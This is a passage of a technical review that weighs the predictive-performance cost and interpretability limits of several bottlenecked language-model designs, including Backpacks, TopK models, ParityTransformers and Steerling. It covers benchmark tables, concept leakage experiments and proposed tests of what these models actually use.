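| LAMBADA, accuracy (%) | 24.7 / 21.3 | 31.6 / 29.7 | 37.5 / 34.9 |
| Wikipedia, perplexity | 71.5 / 79.5 | 49.0 / 52.8 | 40.9 / 42.2 |
| BLiMP, accuracy (%) | 75.6 / 77.8 | 76.2 / 80.4 | 76.3 / 81.9 |

The Backpack's lead over the transformer on web text shrinks from 8 per cent to almost nothing as the models grow. It falls further behind on the BLiMP grammar benchmark, because its score barely rises with size while the transformer's improves by four points. Hewitt and colleagues find it curious that the largest Backpack does better than the transformer on LAMBADA and Wikipedia but worse on BLiMP.

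*Backpack Language Models* includes no transformer with the same number of parameters as a Backpack, but its three transformers allow a rough estimate. Interpolating between them on a logarithmic scale gives a perplexity of about 30.7 for a transformer with 40 million parameters and 21.7 for one with 100 million, and extending the line to 170 million gives about 18. By this estimate, a Backpack's loss is higher than that of an equally large transformer by about 0.03 nats at 40 million parameters, 0.08 at 100 million and 0.10 at 170 million. The gap may therefore grow with scale, but the evidence is only suggestive because the parameter counts are rounded and the last figure is an extrapolation.

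All these models trained for 100,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens. Backpacks also took longer to converge, so a shorter run would probably have favoured the transformers.

### Is the loss in TopK models material?

Takahashi and colleagues trained each TopK model and its dense counterpart at the same width and depth, on the same data and for the same number of steps. This makes theirs one of the cleanest comparisons, and it shows a price that grows with depth:

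| Width | Layers | Dense perplexity | TopK perplexity | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

At width 2,048, going from 8 to 24 layers lowers the dense model's loss by 0.18 nats and the TopK model's by only 0.06. The 8-layer dense model predicts better than the 24-layer TopK model.

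Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance", and describe the benchmark differences as just a few points. The wider models' scores, in per cent, don't support this. ARC has an easy and a challenging set of school science questions.

| Test | Guessing | Dense, 24 layers | TopK, 24 layers | Dense, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
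| ARC-Easy | 25 | 64.1 | 32.6 | 58.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 29.5 | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 37.5 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 25.4 | 27.8 | 22.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.1 |
| LAMBADA | near 0 | 38.8 | 35.1 | 31.9 |

The TopK model loses about four fifths of the dense model's lead over random guessing on ARC-Easy, and about three quarters on HellaSwag. It matches the dense model on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, but the dense model scores close to chance on both, so these ties are weak evidence that TopK preserves performance.

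These drops are larger than one would expect from the perplexities. The dense 24-layer model of width 1,024 has a perplexity of 11.76, close to the wider TopK model's 11.63, but scores higher on ARC-Easy, at 56.3 per cent. The TopK model also does much worse on Wikipedia, with a perplexity of 21.98 against 11.73 for its dense counterpart. The constraint may do more harm on text that differs from the training data, but the pattern isn't consistent, since the smallest TopK model beats its dense counterpart on LAMBADA, with a perplexity of 74.6 against 112.8.

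There may also be errors in the benchmark scores. In a further experiment on k, Takahashi and colleagues report exactly the same accuracy for k = 8 and k = 64 on all six tests, which is very unlikely for two different models. The perplexities from that experiment do vary. They come from 8-layer models of width 1,024:

| k | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
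| Perplexity | 18.75 | 17.32 | 16.55 | 16.13 | 15.91 | 15.89 | 15.81 | 14.67 |

A model that keeps half of its units (k = 512) is 0.07 nats worse than the dense model, and one that keeps 64 is 0.09 nats worse. Most of the gap at k = 64 therefore seems to come from something other than the small number of active units. One possible cause is that the rule keeps the largest signed values, which removes most negative numbers from the residual stream even at k = 512. On Wikipedia, though, k makes a large difference, with perplexity falling from 71.2 at k = 64 to 24.2 at k = 512.

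Leaving the last layer of the same 8-layer model dense lowered its perplexity from 19.40 to 17.06, and leaving the last two dense lowered it to 16.13. LAMBADA perplexity also fell, from 133.9 with no dense layers to 108.8 with one and 74.6 with two, but Wikipedia perplexity rose from 44.9 to 52.9 and 71.2.

Widening the hidden state makes up for some of the loss. An 8-layer TopK model of width 2,048 reaches a perplexity of 12.32, which beats the dense model of width 1,024 but not the dense model of its own width. Perplexity falls to 10.16 at width 4,096, then rises to 10.28 at 8,192.

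### The same loss for more training

Mack and colleagues compared how much training data the ParityTransformer and a dense model needed to reach nearly the same loss. The large ParityTransformer needed 20 billion tokens and the dense model 3 billion, a factor of 6.7. For the small models, with about 200 million parameters, the factor was 9.4.

They chose dense models with the same loss as the ParityTransformers, which qualifies their statement that ParityTransformers match or outperform the dense models on all metrics. The statement is also not quite true of the large model with extra training terms, which they used for most of the interpretability tests. Its loss was 2.842, compared with 2.828 for the dense model, and it scored 26.4 per cent on LAMBADA, compared with 29.3 per cent.

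The number of tokens a dense model needs to reach the target loss depends on whether its run finishes as planned. Training usually ends with a falling learning rate, which lowers the loss, and a run that stops early misses much of this benefit. Mack and colleagues planned one large dense run for 26 billion tokens and stopped it at 6.82 billion, when it came within 1 per cent of the target loss. Another run, planned for 3 billion tokens, completed its schedule and also reached the target. They rightly use the completed run for the large model, because the stopped run would have given a factor of only 2.9. But the small dense model's run was stopped early, at 2.13 billion of a planned 10 billion tokens. A completed schedule would probably have needed fewer tokens, so the factor of 9.4 may be too low.

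Each token also takes longer to process. The table gives training speed in thousands of tokens per second on four H200 GPUs. The "stored" column covers layers that keep a learned dictionary in memory and score every feature.

| Model | Dense | Parity | Stored dictionary | Parameters with stored dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2 levels | 1,410 | 958 | 305 | 1.0 billion |
| Small, 3 levels | 1,410 | 684 | 86 | 3.4 billion |
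| Large, 2 levels | 255 | 209 | 81 | 4.5 billion |
| Large, 3 levels | 255 | 165 | out of memory | 14.2 billion |

The ParityTransformer is 1.2 to 2.1 times slower than a dense model, while the stored dictionaries make training 3 to 16 times slower when they fit in memory. The largest dictionary failed when each GPU held a full copy of the model, and Mack and colleagues didn't try splitting it across GPUs.

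Multiplying the two factors shows that the large two-level version needs about 8 times the training resources of a dense model, and the small one about 14 times. The upper end of Mack and colleagues' estimate for the large model, 8 to 14 times, therefore seems to come from the small one. Most of the increase comes from the additional tokens, so faster code alone would not remove it.

### What Steerling's benchmarks compare

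Guide Labs compared Steerling with open models of similar size on seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts for comparison. The scores are in per cent, and the last column averages the six tests other than GSM8K.

| Model | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
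| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs says that the other models used 2 to 16 times more compute and that Steerling comes within about 10 per cent of their average. The first figure is each competitor's training compute divided by Steerling's, so it doesn't measure how much the concept module reduces predictive performance. The release post, *Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, February 2026), gave the range as 2 to 10. The later report also says that Steerling beats models trained with comparable compute, which is hard to reconcile with every competitor having used at least twice as much.

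The second figure is about right, since the six competitors average 57.8. But that average includes two weaker models, and OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead of Steerling. Steerling's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during a final training stage that included a lot of maths. Guide Labs supplied Steerling's scores and took the others from published model reports, so the test procedures may differ.

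Choices unrelated to the concepts can change these scores by more than the gap in question. In one trial, Guide Labs continued training from the same checkpoint with two different schedules for blanking out words. The model scored 41.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with one schedule and 28.0 per cent with the other.

The company's series of small models, trained with and without the concept module at a range of compute budgets, provides better evidence. The company reports that the module causes a "small, fixed" offset and no growing penalty. The offset is in the exponents of the fitted curves. For next-token models, the lowest loss scales as compute to the power −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For diffusion models, the exponents are −0.053 and −0.072.

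Guide Labs attributes the steeper curves for models with concepts to the fixed size of the concept library, although taken literally the curves mean that these models eventually predict better than models without concepts. The concept module makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling, so it handicaps the smallest models most. The exponents therefore can't show how much the module worsens prediction at 8 billion parameters. Measuring that requires the difference in loss at equal compute, which the company's summary doesn't include.

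The company also used the small models to predict that Steerling's loss would be 2.61. It was 2.72, so the error was about as large as several of the differences in the first table. Steerling's loss is an upper bound used for diffusion models, so it isn't comparable with the losses in that table. A small drop in predictive performance would be unsurprising in any case, because the remainder passes on whatever the concepts leave out.

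Guide Labs ran one closely matched test of the training that makes Steerling respond to steering. Two runs of 10 billion tokens differed only in this training, and both averaged about 52 per cent across five benchmarks. This suggests that the steering training lowers benchmark scores very little, if at all.

### Measuring the price properly

The losses in the first table can't be used to rank the designs, because loss is an average per token and so depends on how finely the text is split. The TopK model and the ParityTransformer both have roughly a billion parameters and were trained on about 20 billion tokens from the same collection of educational web pages. Their losses are 2.45 and 2.81, but their vocabularies have 32,000 and 50,304 tokens, respectively. If a model's total loss on a passage of 1,000 tokens is 3,000 nats, its loss per token is 3.0 and its perplexity is 20.1. Splitting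 the same passage into 1,100 tokens, with the same total loss, gives a loss per token of 2.73 and a perplexity of 15.3, although the prediction is no better.

Comparing the differences is safer but still unreliable. Tamkin and colleagues adapted a finished model, Takahashi and colleagues trained from scratch, and Hewitt and colleagues gave the constrained model extra parameters. The designs also restrict different parts of the network, and a looser bottleneck reduces predictive performance less partly because it leaves more for a reader to interpret.

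A fair test would train every design and a dense model on the same text, with the same vocabulary and the same total compute, including the compute for the bottleneck. It would tune the learning rate separately for each and repeat the runs from several random starting points. It would also need several model sizes, because the TopK and Backpack results both suggest that the performance gap may grow with size. It would plot loss against a shared measure of readability, so that a design that barely constrains the model wouldn't be favored for its low loss alone. Mack and colleagues paid about $640 for each of their largest models, so thirty such runs would cost under $20,000.

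## What can the model still compute outside the readable part?

What a reader can account for depends on which computations each design restricts:

| Design | Must take the readable form | Stays unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks on attention heads | everything the heads write | MLP blocks, attention weights |
| Backpack | every vector in the final sum | the transformer that sets the weights |
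| TopK model | the state each sparse layer passes on | work inside each layer, the last two layers |
| ParityTransformer | what MLP blocks read | attention, what MLP blocks write, the final map |
| Steerling | the concept parts of the last hidden state | all earlier layers, the remainder |
| Rationale model | the words the predictor receives | the selector, the predictor's own workings |

### Where the unrestricted work happens

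The codebook language models that Tamkin and colleagues steered restrict only the attention heads. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, the 16 heads each pass on eight codes per token, which together can carry about 1,456 bits. The MLP block then adds 1,024 unrestricted numbers, which hold 16,384 bits at 16 bits each, and no code has to reflect what that block computed.

When the attention heads output codes, anything the model uses about earlier words must reach the current position as codes, because a transformer can move information between positions only through attention. For example, when the model predicts the word after "at Toulon in", everything it uses about "Toulon" has passed through codes. What the MLP blocks compute from those codes is still unreadable.

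In a Backpack, about 124 million of the 170 million parameters choose how much weight each sense gets. We can read exactly what a sense adds to each score, but not why it received its weight. These weights can carry the decisive information, as Chen and Kim found when they swapped them between singular and plural sentences.

Deleting a word's senses therefore doesn't remove all of the word's influence. In "The nurse said that", "nurse" could make the transformer give more weight to a sense of "that" which favours "she". This may help explain why more than half of the excess gender bias remained after Hewitt and colleagues removed sense 10, although the noun's other senses could also be responsible. Removing all 16 of the noun's senses would isolate the bias that comes through the weights.

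TopK models cannot bypass the bottleneck in their sparse layers, because the constraint applies to the whole residual stream. But the blocks inside each layer work on dense vectors, and the two dense layers at the end can compute intermediate results that never appear in a sparse state. In the 8-layer models of Takahashi and colleagues, those two are a quarter of the layers.

Steerling's computation is unrestricted until the final step, when its concept module receives a finished hidden state. The module can therefore show which concepts contribute to a score, but not how the earlier layers computed them.

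### When a unit holds more than its label

A readable unit can also carry information that its label leaves out. One way is through its exact strength. Tamkin and colleagues give an example in which a later layer reads a single number x and computes three scores from it:

| Strength x | x | 2x − 1 | 5x − 7 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 | first |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | second |
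| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | third |

A later layer can treat low, medium and high strengths of the same unit as three different features, so a reader who sees only that the unit is active would miss the difference. TopK models, ParityTransformers and Steerling all pass strengths to later layers. Mack and colleagues write that "there is no hidden channel" by which unrepresented structure could influence the MLP blocks. Information reaches those blocks only through the features, but the strengths of the features could still carry unlabelled content.

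Codes avoid this problem because they are either on or off, but they can carry information in combination. Suppose two codes are each active half the time, independently, and a later layer responds when exactly one of them is active. Neither code alone predicts the response, so looking up the passages for each code separately would reveal no pattern.

### Experiments on leakage

Researchers have studied this problem most directly in concept bottleneck models, where they know what each unit is supposed to mean. They call the extra content "leakage". The experiments below use images and artificial data, not language models.

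Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", in images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives, so both concepts were always absent. A second network received only the two concept probabilities and had to decide whether the digit was odd or even. It got 69 per cent right, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only guessing, at 50 per cent.

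The concept probabilities reveal what an image looks like. A concept network may give both a 9 and a 0 a low probability of being a four, yet give the 9 the higher of the two because it looks more like a four. Both concept scores correlated with the main direction in which the images vary (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. The concept network was trained first, without the odd-or-even labels, so leakage can occur even when training doesn't reward it.

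Training both parts together can make leakage much stronger. In another experiment, the data had three independent concepts, and the label was positive if at least two were present. The model had units for only two of them. If exactly one of those two is present, the label depends on the third, so predicting the label from those two alone gives an AUC of at most 0.875. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.) The model reached 0.999. Each of its two units also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

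Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem. The unit didn't consistently learn that concept, and it sometimes held information about the other two. Steerling's discovered concepts have a similar purpose, so they may not keep other information out of the named concepts either.

Steerling's independence loss removes linear correlation between the named and discovered parts. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, an earlier method that also removes correlation, and could still predict each of three digit concepts from any of the model's concept representations. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. For example, if a is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and b is a², the two are uncorrelated, but a completely determines b.

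Steerling may leak less than these models, because information that fits no concept can go into the remainder. It also multiplies each activation by one fixed vector, which limits what a single concept can add to the scores. How much its named units leak has to be measured separately.

### Do yes-or-no concepts prevent leakage?

Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 removes the information in its exact value. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared rounded and unrounded scores on two artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the label. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as expected without leakage.

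*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) states that such "hard" models, by definition, can't leak. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree. They found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, made by splitting the digit images at random, captured more information about the data than one might expect.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the models are trained. In Parisini and colleagues' hard models, the final part learns to predict from the true concept labels, so it never learns to exploit the concept detector's mistakes. If it learned from the detector's output instead, a "four" detector that wrongly responds to some nines could help it recognise odd numbers.

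The number of concepts also affects how much information the labels can miss. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, even if each question is meaningless. A single code in a codebook can only be on or off, but the Wikipedia model has 384 heads with eight active codes each, so combinations of codes can carry a lot of information that no single code's label describes.

### Measuring leakage

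Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. A unit leaks information about the task if

I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label).

One of their artificial tasks has two concepts, and the label is positive if either is present. Suppose each is present half the time, independently. A unit for the first concept could output 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.3 when only the other is present and 0.1 when neither is. Rounding these outputs always gives the correct answer for the first concept, so the unit looks perfectly accurate. But the unrounded output provides 0.81 bits about the label, which is enough to determine it completely and 0.5 bits more than the true concept provides (0.31 bits).

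When the team trained a model on this task with little weight on getting the concepts right, the first unit's activations strongly predicted both the label and the other concept. They also report that their leakage scores predict well how different models respond when a person corrects a concept. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, and whose "tumour grade" unit also encodes whether the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too.

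Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their mutual information measure depended on the classifier used to compute it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a different check for leakage. It adds concepts one by one, starting with those least related to the label, and compares at each step how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the label. If the learned concepts predict it better than the true ones, they are leaking information.

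A low leakage score can also mean that the model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures, with one training run each. The standard concept bottleneck had a concept-to-task leakage score of 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a whole vector and so has more room for extra content, scored 0.098. ECBM, which predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, had the lowest score, 0.002.

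*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage and notes that performance can drop substantially when the predictor is restricted to the bottleneck. Low leakage in Steerling's named units would therefore mean little without a measure of how much the model relies on its remainder.

### Compared with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream approximates everything the stream holds at that point, including what attention wrote there. Researchers can measure what it misses by running the model on the reconstructed states and checking how much the loss rises. A ParityTransformer's features describe the input to its MLP blocks exactly but don't cover attention, and this gap doesn't show up as a reconstruction error.

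Mack and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "feature": a direction that an autoencoder returns, an active part that later computation depends on, and a property of the text itself. The units of a built-in bottleneck are features in the second sense, at least for the blocks that read them, but they may not correspond to properties of the text.

According to Mack and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that automatic descriptions scored nearly as well for autoencoders trained on transformers with random parameters as for those trained on ordinary trained transformers. An autoencoder's readable descriptions can therefore come from patterns in the text even when the model has learned nothing.

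### Would a second training run find the same features?

Takahashi and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) for the point that an autoencoder's features change with the random seed. They also cite Leask and colleagues (2025), who say in their title that sparse autoencoders "do not find canonical units of analysis". A given model with a built-in bottleneck has only one set of units, so this source of variation disappears. But retraining the whole model with a new seed could produce different units.

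A TopK model's architecture treats all coordinates alike before training, so nothing in it makes unit 894 respond to "work" again in a second run, though a unit with another number might. ParityTransformers have the same feature directions in every run, but training determines what activates them. Steerling's named concepts should be more stable because their labels assign a meaning to each numbered unit in advance, but its discovered concepts have no preassigned meanings.

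There is little evidence on this. Takahashi and colleagues follow units through a single training run, which shows stability over time but not between runs. Tamkin and colleagues interpret only one trained codebook model per dataset. Some sense roles appear in both the English and the Chinese Backpack models, which hints that roles can recur between models, but the gender edit that worked best used sense 10 in English and sense 15 in Chinese.

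In the three-concept experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues did repeat the training. Their unlabelled unit predicted the missing concept with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4 between runs. Some of this apparent instability may come from arbitrary signs, because an AUC near 0 means that the unit represents the concept with the opposite sign, which is just as informative as an AUC near 1.

Rationale models have the clearest measurements, and some, such as HardKuma, varied widely from run to run.

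A fair comparison with autoencoders would require training two bottleneck models and two dense models from different seeds, then fitting an autoencoder to each dense model. Researchers could then match features by the passages that activate them and count how many have a close match. Fitting both autoencoders to the same dense model would make the test too easy for them, because it leaves out the variation between models.

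### Tests of what the model uses

A swap test replaces a readable part with the corresponding part from another text and checks whether the prediction changes to fit that text. The test has to replace the information everywhere it is stored, and it needs random swaps as a control. A successful swap shows that the readable part can determine the output, but not that it normally does so alone.

Researchers can test how much the model depends on the unrestricted path by deleting it from a finished model or by training a new model without it. Deletion is quicker, but the model never ran without the path during training, so a large drop in performance may partly reflect the disruption. Retraining avoids this problem but produces a different model. For TopK units, researchers could also test how much the exact strengths matter by replacing every active strength with the unit's average and measuring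 how much the loss rises.

Probing trains a classifier to detect a concept in whatever bypasses the bottleneck. If a good classifier does no better than chance, the bypass probably doesn't carry the concept. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but only removing it can show whether the model uses it.

The table shows how the designs have done on these tests and on retraining with new seeds:

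| Design | Swaps or edits | Unrestricted path removed | Probe of what is left | New seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | passed on number sequences; topic steering in English | on number sequences, 64% valid transitions with one code, 96% with 128 | open | open |
| Backpack | edits work for some senses | can't remove the weights | open | open |
| TopK model | a few steering samples | without dense layers, loss rises by 0.18 nats | open | open |
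| ParityTransformer | edits flip answers on three tasks | bottlenecks before attention gave less readable features | open | open |
| Steerling | steering works; no swap | a smaller model lost almost half its gain over guessing on HellaSwag | concepts easier to detect in the concept part | open |
| Rationale model | unselected words have no effect if the selection is fixed | guaranteed for unselected words | leftover words still predict the label | large variation |

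The removal test can't be applied to the Backpack because the weights are part of its prediction. Hewitt and colleagues expect that a Backpack whose weights didn't depend on the context wouldn't be expressive enough to model language.

Codebooks have the strongest swap result, but it comes from a number-sequence model with codebooks on both its attention and MLP blocks. We can't assume it holds for the steered English models, whose MLP blocks are unrestricted. A closer test would put codebooks on both kinds of block in a language model, then swap the codes that represent a feature with a known effect on the next word, such as whether the subject is singular or plural.
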